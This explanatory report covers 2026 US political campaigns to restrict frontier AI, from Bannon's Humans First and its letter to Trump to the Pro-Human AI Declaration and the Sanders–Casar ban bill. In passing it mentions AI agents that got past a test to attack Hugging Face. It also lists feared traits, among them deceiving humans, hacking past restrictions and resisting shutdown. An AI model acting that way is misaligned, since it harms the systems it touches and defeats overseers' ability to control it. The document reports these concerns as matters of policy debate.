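Like Hawley, *War Room* attacks transhumanism, the hope of surpassing human limits, and it began doing so years before most politicians took an interest in AI. Joe Allen, a former concert rigger turned technology writer, spent five years discussing transhumanism with Bannon on the program. Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, describes their subject as the idea that people are merging with machines through AI, robots and smartphones. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen thinks transhumanism is common among the Silicon Valley leaders behind the AI boom. He says it should worry Christians in particular, because it implies that human invention can supersede God's creation.

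Allen's objection differs from the fear of losing control of AI, because he would still object if engineers built a superintelligence that obeyed them perfectly and used it to redesign human beings. He says he was never convinced that AI will bring collective ruin. But he found that the researchers who fear it shared some of his concerns, and he thought their warnings could start a social movement even if exaggerated.

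Bannon has criticized Trump's AI policy over jobs. AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns*, which draws on ABC News, reports that Bannon used his podcast to attack the administration's pledge of billions of dollars for AI infrastructure, warning that the president's agenda would "crush the working class". According to Fortune (2026), by June 2026 *War Room* was running "episode after episode" against AI companies over copyright theft and the destruction of jobs.

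Bannon blames the same few men for the threat to workers and the threat to humanity. He titled one podcast episode "Stopping the AI Oligarchs From Stealing Humanity", and said in it that Silicon Valley does "not care about the little guy". Curi reported that he said at the Washington meeting in September that "the American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". He also predicted that AI companies would eventually ask the public for bailouts.

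### From *War Room* to Humans First

In 2025 Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and lobbies on the dangers of AI. Allen says they began talking that summer about creating a popular movement. Zhang and a colleague incorporated an organization called Humans First in January 2026, the center lent it money, and Allen left *War Room* to help start it. The name is a phrase Allen had been using to sum up his views since at least May 2025.

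The researchers needed help because few voters shared their main concern about AI. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about the technology, below job losses and the effect on human relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Bannon and Allen had a large audience that already distrusted technology companies.

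Humans First began as a nonpartisan group with a left and a right coalition. In March it held at least nine town halls, a tour that Allen promoted on *War Room*. In Florida the group campaigned for Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would require a parent's consent before a child could open an account with a companion chatbot. The state senate had passed the bill, but the house speaker refused to hold a vote. At a church in Manhattan, organizers urged politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their biggest investors. They also told the audience that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone.

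In April, after about a month, Humans First became a purely conservative organization. Its new chair was Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organize the rally before the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer explained the change by saying that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways". Attacks on the group's origins by conservatives close to Trump were another likely reason, according to Transformer. Allen left because he wanted a movement outside the parties.

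These critics call Humans First "astroturf", meaning a campaign that wealthy interests disguise as a popular one. They point out that the Center for AI Safety received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy between late 2022 and early 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds Open Philanthropy, which grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz. That could be true even though the group has not yet repaid its loan from the center. She would not disclose the size of the loan.

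The critics are right about who set up the organization, but its message did not come from the center. Allen attacked transhumanism on *War Room* for years before he met Hendrycks and Zhang. Kremer says she joined because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped people take their own lives.

Many of Humans First's supporters turned out to oppose data centers rather than to demand limits on frontier AI, which is the larger difficulty for anyone who wants those limits. In the summer of 2026 the group held a national day of protest against data centers. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people gathered in wildfire smoke and heavy rain to oppose a planned CoreWeave data center. None of the protesters who spoke to Transformer's reporter knew much about Humans First beyond its name. The group then announced a bus tour against data centers for September. Local anger brought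 it crowds that a warning about superintelligence might not have drawn, but also shifted its campaign toward blocking data centers.

### What Bannon asked Trump to do

Bannon's most specific demand is in a letter that Humans First sent to Trump on May 15, 2026. More than 60 people signed it, and WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* counts about three dozen church leaders among them. As Mills reported, the letter compares AI to nuclear systems and aviation. It warns that the most powerful models can or soon will help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets.

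The signers wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. They asked Trump to impose the testing by executive order, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level".

It did go further than his usual warnings. He has spoken of the "bottomless pit abyss of the downside" of AI, but no particular rule follows from a phrase like that. His specific demands would stop two things:

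- **Release of unapproved models.** Trump would require companies to get the government's approval before they deployed a potentially dangerous frontier model. This would be a standing requirement, like the certification of new aircraft, and not a pause that ends on a certain date.
- **China's access to American AI.** The United States would cut China off from American chips and technology at once. Bannon gave no date or condition for ending the cutoff.

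The approval rule would be a frontier limit, but like the safety condition in Sanders's data center bill, it would not restrict training or internal use. The signers also do not specify which models are "potentially dangerous" or what result would make a model fail.

This demand is tied much less closely to other causes than Sanders's data center bill is. The letter mentions threats to children, workers and the American "way of life", which probably helped to attract signatures. But Trump could have granted the request in full without saving any jobs or keeping any children off chatbots. In this case populists used their grievances to gather support for a frontier limit without requiring that those grievances be settled first.

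### Why he prefers an order to a law

At the Washington meeting, Bannon explained why he wanted Trump to act rather than Congress. Shepard and Birnbaum quote him as saying that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", because the technology, its opportunities and its dangers are all complicated. He was right that Congress would be slower than Trump, who could sign an order in an afternoon. The House was due to leave Washington that Thursday until after the November elections, and any AI bill had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

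Presidential action would not make the subject simpler, however, because officials would still have to decide which models to test and what counts as a pass. The president could issue an order quickly, but writing the rules that give it force could take months.

The president also needs legal authority. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only if it rests on a law passed by Congress or on the president's constitutional powers. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report the results of safety tests on their largest models, but he did not require them to get approval. If a president forbade a company to release a model, the company could argue in court that Congress had never given him that power. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and a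 later president could also revoke an order that Bannon supported.

Presidents have clearer authority over exports. According to Transformer, the Trump administration has already imposed export controls on models it considers dangerous. This is some evidence that executive action can restrict frontier AI, although these controls restrict foreigners' access and the company can still use the model at home.

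The route's greatest weakness is that Bannon has little leverage. Unlike Sanders, who can introduce a bill without Trump's approval, Bannon gets nothing unless Trump agrees. Trump's allies therefore have to persuade him without seeming disloyal, and their letter praised the "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" he had already shown. Kremer told Transformer, "I know the president can be moved on issues." Allen, who is less deferential, told Spitfire News that he did not support Trump for his handling of AI, that Trump had recently been wrong more than once, and that the issue was splitting Trump's base.

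Trump's decisions in the weeks after the letter show that its signers could count on little from him. The White House was already weighing stronger oversight of AI, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that many in Washington had considered an executive order certain. Trump postponed the signing within days of the letter because he worried that the policy could weaken America's lead in AI. He then signed an order on June 2, according to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

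The June order led to a framework for reviewing frontier systems, but companies take part voluntarily. On September 9, ARI (2026), the group that Brad Carson leads, was still asking the White House to publish the framework. The signers of the May letter had insisted that review be mandatory and that the government approve models, but the framework requires neither. Mills had reported that even officials who favored testing no longer thought the government should approve models. The letter also deserves little credit for the review, because the White House was considering its options before the letter arrived.

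### The Republicans who want faster development

Bannon's opponents inside the party are often called accelerationists. In January 2026 a White House correspondent for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, told Bannon on *War Room* that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). One, led by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants AI developed quickly, and the other three have united against it.

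The accelerationists' main argument is that the United States must stay ahead of China. In May, the prevailing view in the White House was that America would win by keeping regulation light and overturning most state AI laws. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said of a moratorium, "We will lose the race." This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone, because a country that fell behind in AI could also lose military and economic power.

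They also dispute the forecasts of lost jobs. Trump has conceded that AI will probably have a large effect on the labor market, but Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reports that his team expects it to create "a lot" of new jobs. Bannon thinks the working class will lose. Neither prediction helps much in deciding whether the government should approve frontier models.

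Some accelerationists attack the campaigners themselves. Nathan Leamer compared Kremer to a general who led the storming of the Bastille. Leamer helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen's firm and an OpenAI co-founder. Kremer replies that the industry has bought politicians from Washington down to county commissions. She says her side can never match the industry's money but can mobilize voters.

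Bannon answers the argument about China with his proposed quarantine. If China had no American chips and could not copy American technology, the United States could regulate its own companies with less fear of losing its lead. He told the Washington audience that China should have "no free ride off American technology". The reply is coherent, because a Chinese laboratory with less computing power would find it harder to catch up while American officials tested a model.

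But he also wanted the quarantine to come first, which could indefinitely delay the domestic rules the May letter had asked for. Trump was not obviously moving toward a quarantine. After meeting President Xi Jinping in May, he said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", which is closer to the treaty Sanders wants.

### From "hoax" to accord

On September 14, 2026, the day before Bannon's speech, Trump belittled the push by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow their most advanced work. In social media posts, he called fears of an existential threat from AI "a hoax" and rejected new federal guardrails, citing the economy and the US lead over China. Bannon appealed for executive action anyway. He told the audience that he and Sanders had "a quite different opinion of the president of the United States" but had to rise above partisanship.

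Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". An executive order issued the same day required federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The companies committed to internal and external reviews of their technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "almost like a constitution". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of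 regulating them.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The White House then set deadlines for the companies' promises. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors a month before the standards are settled.

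The accord contains no frontier limit, because a voluntary promise is not a binding rule. If an auditor found that a model could help make a biological weapon, the accord would give the government no power to stop the company from releasing it. The reviews could still be useful, since outside auditors may discover dangers that a company missed or preferred not to mention, and Congress could later make the reviews compulsory. If a company copied its promises into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, the state could also penalize it for breaking them. But the penalty would come from SB 53, one of the state laws that the White House has tried to override.

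In May, Bannon asked for compulsory testing and government approval. The accord instead provides for voluntary review and auditors hired by the companies, and it leaves much of the work to the men he calls oligarchs. Trump's stated reason for recommending it was that "the biggest people in the world signed that", and a *War Room* listener would distrust it for much the same reason.

The argument that Bannon influenced Trump relies mostly on timing. Within 15 days, Trump went from mocking the fears to holding a signing ceremony, with an election five weeks away and part of his base demanding action. Pressure from the right may have made it harder for him to do nothing.

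But other pressure on Trump had been building since early September, when Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI. On the weekend before Trump's "hoax" posts, the head of Anthropic published his essay, which the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly endorsed. The promise of external reviews is much closer to Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators than to the approval system in the May letter. Trump had not moved far from his earlier position, since he rejected new federal rules on September 14 and the accord imposed none. No term of the accord can be traced to Bannon, and the companies' own offers explain its contents better than his campaign does.

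## Joint declarations by left and right

Almost seven months before he wrote to Trump, Bannon signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, organized the call. In 2026 the institute brought the left and right together twice more, for a long declaration of principles in March and for the Washington meeting in September where Bannon and Sanders spoke. Over that time the coalition gained unions, churches and bereaved parents, and the prohibition became one of its many demands.

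### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported, Bannon joined scientists and celebrities in asking for a ban. The demand in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there is both:

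- a broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

A short introduction mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and human extinction as reasons for concern. To address these concerns, the signers ask only for the prohibition.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi traces the petition to a March 2023 open letter in which the institute proposed pausing the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. The prohibition proposed in 2025 covers a narrower kind of AI but has no end date.

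*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, names signers from several camps. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck represented the populist right. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, was the best-known Democrat. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are among the most cited scientists in the world. The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026, more than 71,000 people had signed, including 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō.

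The signers did not all describe the demand the same way. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In practice, this requirement differs little from a ban while scientists disagree about whether a system is safe, because nobody may build it until they agree.

A more serious weakness is that the signers demanded a frontier limit but left the hard parts of the law to others. They did not say who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists, whether a poll or a vote would show public buy-in, or what a company must stop doing. Developers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, so a ban on development needs an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of computing used in a training run.

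In a poll the institute published with the petition, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5 percent as an opponent, including people with no opinion. The 64 percent figure is the better measure of support for the ban.

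### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

About 90 people met in New Orleans in late January 2026 to agree on a longer text. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, opened the meeting by claiming that 95 percent of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated. The participants ratified 33 principles, which the institute published on March 4 as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

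Most of the principles address harms that people already complain about. The signers say that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to chatbots, and that chatbots, like drugs, must pass tests before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking. They want criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. On concentrated power, they oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts and undue company influence over the rules.

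The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people in most jobs, but no principle deals with work alone. The closest call for shared prosperity and for democratic support before AI transforms work and society.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the labor federation, noticed the gap. It supported "the spirit" of the principles and, in an attached statement, asked for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI in the workplace and a say for workers in research and development. None of its eight policy requests mentions superintelligence. It also warned against accepting AI adoption as inevitable and urged people to recognize the technology's limits, a different concern from the fear that AI will become too capable.

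Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio and Russell all signed again. The new signers came largely from the organized left. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. On the right, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders joined. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, also signed. The declaration has just over 900 individual signers and 313 organizations, far fewer than the petition, because the institute invited only organizations and prominent individuals to sign.

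Adding other causes to a declaration against superintelligence helps mainly by attracting organizations. A union or a church can contact its members, pay for advertising and visit a senator year after year, which thousands of separate signers cannot easily do. But a teachers' union that signed to protect children's privacy may not put much effort into opposing superintelligence.

### How the prohibition changed

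The declaration keeps the prohibition almost word for word, as the comparison shows.

| Subject | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Prohibition on development | Prohibition on development |
| Scientific condition for lifting it | Broad consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably" | Broad consensus that it "can be done safely and controllably" |
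| Public condition for lifting it | Strong public buy-in | Strong public buy-in |
| Other advanced AI | No demand | Off-switches; no design that lets a system improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown; review before development where control is in doubt |
| Children | No demand | No exploitation through emotional attachment; chatbot testing before release |
| Work | No demand | Broadly shared prosperity; democratic support for major changes |
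| Concentrated power | No demand | No monopolies, bailouts or undue influence over the rules |

The change from "will" to "can" makes the scientific condition slightly weaker. Suppose researchers found a reliable but slow and expensive way to control superintelligence, and doubted that companies in a race would use it. They could agree that superintelligence *can* be built safely without agreeing that it *will* be. Congress could then lift the ban under the declaration but not under the earlier petition. The drafters may not have intended any difference.

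Other principles make up for this, because they would restrict AI well before it reached superintelligence. The declaration rules out systems designed to replicate or improve themselves autonomously, with no condition for lifting the ban. It would also require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people might be unable to control, and the reviewers could prohibit the system. Neither Hawley's testing bill nor Bannon's letter to Trump goes that far, since both concentrate on what happens before release.

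The effect of the rule on self-improvement depends on what "autonomously" means. Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors. The rule would change little if a company could comply by having an employee approve each step, but it would halt some of the most important work at the leading laboratories if it covered any project in which AI does most of the research.

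As written, the declaration is the stronger document on frontier AI, but Hardin did not mention its prohibition on superintelligence in the coalition's March announcement. Hardin instead singled out the principles on legal personhood for AI, labels for AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives. The two principles that the announcement described as most popular were that humanity must stay in control, with 83 percent support, and that companies must not exploit children, with 77 percent.

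In the March poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, and 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI. Polls tend to favor their sponsors' causes, and few people would object to waiting for proof of safety. Even so, campaigners have little reason to hide the ban when its support is only four points lower. They seem to have led with children because parents already care about the subject, whereas many voters support a ban on superintelligence but don't often think about it.

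The declaration avoids a problem in Sanders's data center bill by not making the end of the superintelligence ban depend on progress on jobs or children's safety. Congress could settle either issue without weakening the case for the ban. But nothing ties the ban to those popular issues, so a legislator could quietly drop it.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The institute held its Pro-Human Assembly at a Washington hotel on September 15, 2026. The organizers wanted to push Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that several hundred people attended.

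Curi's list of speakers, published the day before, was even more varied than the declaration's list of signers. It included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the previous week; Senator Marsha Blackburn; Casar; and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had lost a congressional primary centered on AI safety. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt were also due to speak.

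The program covered many subjects besides superintelligence. On a panel about children's safety, two parents described harmful and misleading conversations their children had with chatbots before killing themselves. Shepard and Birnbaum reported that Judd discussed bias against women in AI, while the institute's experts spoke about automated weapons and superintelligence without human oversight.

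Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who had campaigned against the 2025 moratorium on state laws, was also an announced speaker. She told Curi that parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Blackburn had made passage of that act one of her conditions for supporting the moratorium. If bereaved parents reject such a trade, senators will find it harder to present it as a victory for children. Garcia did not say whether a law that protected children but left out frontier AI would count as bad.

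Weingarten wanted politicians to promise to give safety the same priority as innovation. Her model was an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. The example shows that two speakers could mean very different things by "safety."

Sanders and Bannon shared a dislike of technology billionaires, but they also agreed about the risk from AI itself. Sanders warned that AI smarter than people could escape human control, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". Bannon, who followed him, said the senator had done "a great job of summarizing the risk". Both thought that AI companies held too much power and that the pledges Anthropic and OpenAI had just made were no substitute for government action. Sanders added that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" rather than a progressive or conservative issue.

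Sanders previewed the superintelligence bill he was preparing with Casar, but Bannon preferred executive action. Curi found that speakers across the event largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what the safeguards should be.

Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. The event had less visible effect on Republican leaders. House Speaker Mike Johnson held that companies, not Congress, should police safety. House leaders rejected a moratorium on development, but NPR noted that the House planned to vote as early as the day of the Assembly on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to shield households from energy costs tied to data centers.

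### A treaty or a quarantine

Sanders and Bannon disagreed most sharply about China. Sanders asked Trump to use the following week's summit with President Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence. Bannon wanted the United States to cut China off from American technology, with "no chips, no black marketed chips", before regulating AI at home.

Sanders had been working toward a treaty since the spring, when he held a discussion at the Capitol with American and Chinese scientists. In a transcript published by Pekingnology, the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi described the Statement on Superintelligence as a joint effort with Tegmark and another Chinese expert, Xue Lan. Bannon had therefore endorsed a statement that scientists in China also supported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to the Capitol discussion, arguing that the real threat to AI safety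 was letting another country "set the global standard".

*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, released on May 11, asked Trump and Xi to let scientists share technical information and agree on red lines for dangerous AI behavior, and to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence. This plan was more gradual than the pause Sanders demanded in September, and perhaps more realistic, since scientists can exchange findings before governments trust each other.

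The dispute affects how long any American limit could last. If Chinese laboratories were one year behind and kept up their pace, a two-year pause by the United States alone would leave it a year behind. Congress would probably lift the limit long before then, however worried it was about losing control of AI. A prohibition that depends on scientific consensus could need to last much longer than two years.

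Bannon's quarantine could slow China, so the United States could pause for longer before losing its lead. But it could also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, in an industry that no American inspector would see.

A treaty could remove the pressure to race, but only if the United States and China could each check that the other was obeying. Bannon's distrust is reasonable here, because if China cheated secretly, the treaty would slow the United States without making it safer. Inspectors would need to know where the large collections of chips are and what companies train on them. China would have little reason to admit inspectors if it got nothing in return, and access to American chips is one thing it might want.

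The two positions are closer than they sound in one respect, because Sanders's data center bill would block exports of AI chips to any country without laws comparable to those it would require at home. China could in principle regain access by adopting such laws, although they would have to cover labor and the environment as well as safety. Bannon offered China no way to end the quarantine. A compromise might keep the chip controls until China agreed to inspections, but neither man proposed this.

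The split is more damaging because a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, which Sanders could not get without many Republicans. The nationalist voters who listen to Bannon are the most likely to help Sanders win Republican votes for limits on AI, but Bannon tells them that China is the enemy. Trump could make a less formal agreement with Xi on his own, but a later president could abandon it.

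### The charge that extinction warnings serve the industry

Some of the strongest criticism of the alliance came from the left. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect on the day of the Assembly, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued that Coxon's warning had caused mass panic, which they called "the most hostile setting for sound public policy". They suspected that AI companies wanted to slow down because the companies were spending money too fast. In their view, Amodei's plan for leading companies to coordinate their pace would create a cartel, and his remark that the public needs "a stake" in AI was a request for taxpayers' money. They asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws.

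Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, went further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He used the term "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour accepted that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger were sincere. But he argued that a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds worth enormous investment, and that the threat of less careful rivals gives each company an excuse to keep building.

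He also thought the theory behind the warnings was confused. He wrote that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers can describe its behavior as if it had goals, but they are wrong to treat those goals as real causes that could produce new ones, such as a drive to avoid shutdown.

This warning about loose language is fair, but it does not show that the systems are safe. A faulty thermostat can overheat a house without wanting anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways past a test and shared what they found, and the company's systems were just as exposed whether or not the agents had goals in Seymour's sense.

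Leigh Phillips answered the skeptics in Jacobin the day after Seymour's article, in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). He granted that the industry has a record of exaggeration, and that predictions of doom from overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug had failed. But he pointed out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf eventually comes. He urged the left to examine the evidence instead of guessing at motives. He said many of those who call for stronger precautions are academics, regulators and whistleblowers outside the industry. His examples include Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the danger to banks' infrastructure.

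Phillips has the stronger argument about motives, since a company can profit from a warning that is also true. But his evidence supports a more modest conclusion than Coxon's. It makes a good case for strict safety rules but a weaker one for banning superintelligence, because Bailey warned about banks, not extinction, and Phillips himself wrote that readers need not find extinction especially plausible to take the dangers seriously.

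The charge of self-interest also fits some proposals better than others. Established companies could benefit if the government let them coordinate their pace, because newer rivals might have to follow rules the leaders had written. They would gain much less from a ban on superintelligence, which many of them have promised investors. The Pro-Human AI Declaration opposes monopolies, bailouts and company influence over regulation, so its signers had already objected to much of what Wimbish and Dayen feared. On this point the populist causes strengthen the campaign against superintelligence, because they make it harder for companies to turn a safety law to their own advantage.

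Existing laws would help with some harms. Competition law can stop a cartel, and consumer law can punish a company that lies about its chatbot. But as Paul Ohm told Hawley's hearing in September, hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an AI agent. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares reliance on laws written for other industries to the shortcuts that programmers take to meet a deadline. It argues that each shortcut makes the next problem harder to fix, and that Congress should therefore create a new expert agency.

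Other critics on the left fear that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. The LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, criticized Sanders for his "flirtations" with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of a ban, and considers an AI investment bubble the real threat. The coalition's record gives little support to the worry about distraction. Only one of 33 principles concerned superintelligence, and the Assembly's program included bereaved parents as well as the researchers, so present harms were, if anything, more likely to draw attention from the ban.

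Voters may not separate the issues as the critics do. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026), Paul Barrett describes a meeting in suburban New Jersey where residents questioned their congresswoman about both data centers and machines that improve themselves. He calls the executives' apocalyptic talk misdirection and the argument about China a canard. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, takes the danger more seriously and argues that reducing it will require confronting the industry's concentrated power.

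Conservative critics also accused the companies of stirring up fear for gain. Strom (2026) argued in *The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies* that they wanted rules to keep out competitors, followed by a bailout. The commentator Mollie Hemingway, quoted in *Mollie Hemingway* (LaChance, 2026), saw an attempt to secure control over AI, and the power to censor, after Trump leaves office. Her concern has some basis, since a government that approves models for safety might also try to influence their answers about politics. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting reviewers to specific threats such as weapons, hacking and loss of control.

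City Journal, a conservative magazine, accused Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez of exploiting "understandable fears about new technology" to impose a radical economic program. Their data center bill partly supports the charge, because most of its conditions for resuming construction concern labor, energy and local communities. But the charge does not apply to the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bannon and Beck could sign because it contains no economic program.

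## The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence

On September 23, 2026, eight days after Sanders shared a stage with Bannon, he and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which contains no economic program either. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence, ban systems with traits that could lead to it, and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would restrict frontier AI far more than Hawley's bills or the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors promoted it as a fight against "AI oligarchs", but its strictest clause would apply no matter who owned the AI and would probably make some of today's models illegal.

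### What the bill would ban

The sponsors announced the bill on September 3 with a one-page summary, then narrowed the bill's main definition before introducing it. The summary's definition included systems that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A model that equaled skilled people at programming, translation and mathematics could have met the first definition, but it would have to surpass people in most fields to meet the second.

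Courts would still have to decide which people to compare a model with. A model might beat the average adult at most mental tasks years before it beat the best specialist in each field, so the choice could determine how soon the ban applied to the leading models.

The alternative definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Evaluators can't test for this by letting a system try, so they would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers or deceiving the people in charge. They could easily disagree about how much those abilities prove.

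The bill therefore also bans what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason, which published a critique of the bill in November, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of them. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe five:

- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
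- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Bernie Sanders's Senate office listed on September 3 among the abilities the bill would ban.

One trait would be enough to make a system illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. Deployment includes use inside the company that built it, which Hawley's testing bill would not restrict. The ban on possession could apply to anyone who had downloaded a copy of such a model, and the ban on funding to investors.

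The bill's ban has no condition for ending it, unlike the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence. Even if researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, the ban would remain until Congress changed the law.

### The pause and the new department

Stan reported that the pause would apply to AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. A data center with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. To stay below the bill's limit, a company would have to train much smaller models than its equipment allows.

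The threshold and the list of traits each make up for a weakness in the other. Officials can estimate the computing for a training run before it starts, but they can't measure a model's abilities until it exists. A fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models as training methods improve, but the precursor ban could still cover them because it depends on what a system can do.

The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. MeriTalk reported after the September 3 announcement that the pause would last until Congress established federal safety rules, but Congress would not have to pass a second law to end it. Sanders's data center bill would make the companies wait for Congress to settle disputes over labor, energy and local consent as well as safety. Under S. 5493 they would wait only for the department, so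 they would have good reason to want it staffed and its rules finished.

The same pressure could produce weak rules. Rules can be clear without being strict, and officials could publish them before anyone knew how to control the systems. A president who wanted fast development could appoint sympathetic officials and end the pause within months. The phrase "fully staffed" could also let a president prolong the pause by leaving some posts empty, since government departments usually have vacancies. Companies would probably have to go to court to end the pause.

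Once the pause ended, a company that wanted to build a new advanced model would have to:

1. get a charter from the department, as any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need one
2. submit a plan before it began development
3. accept monitoring for dangerous capabilities at every stage of the model's life
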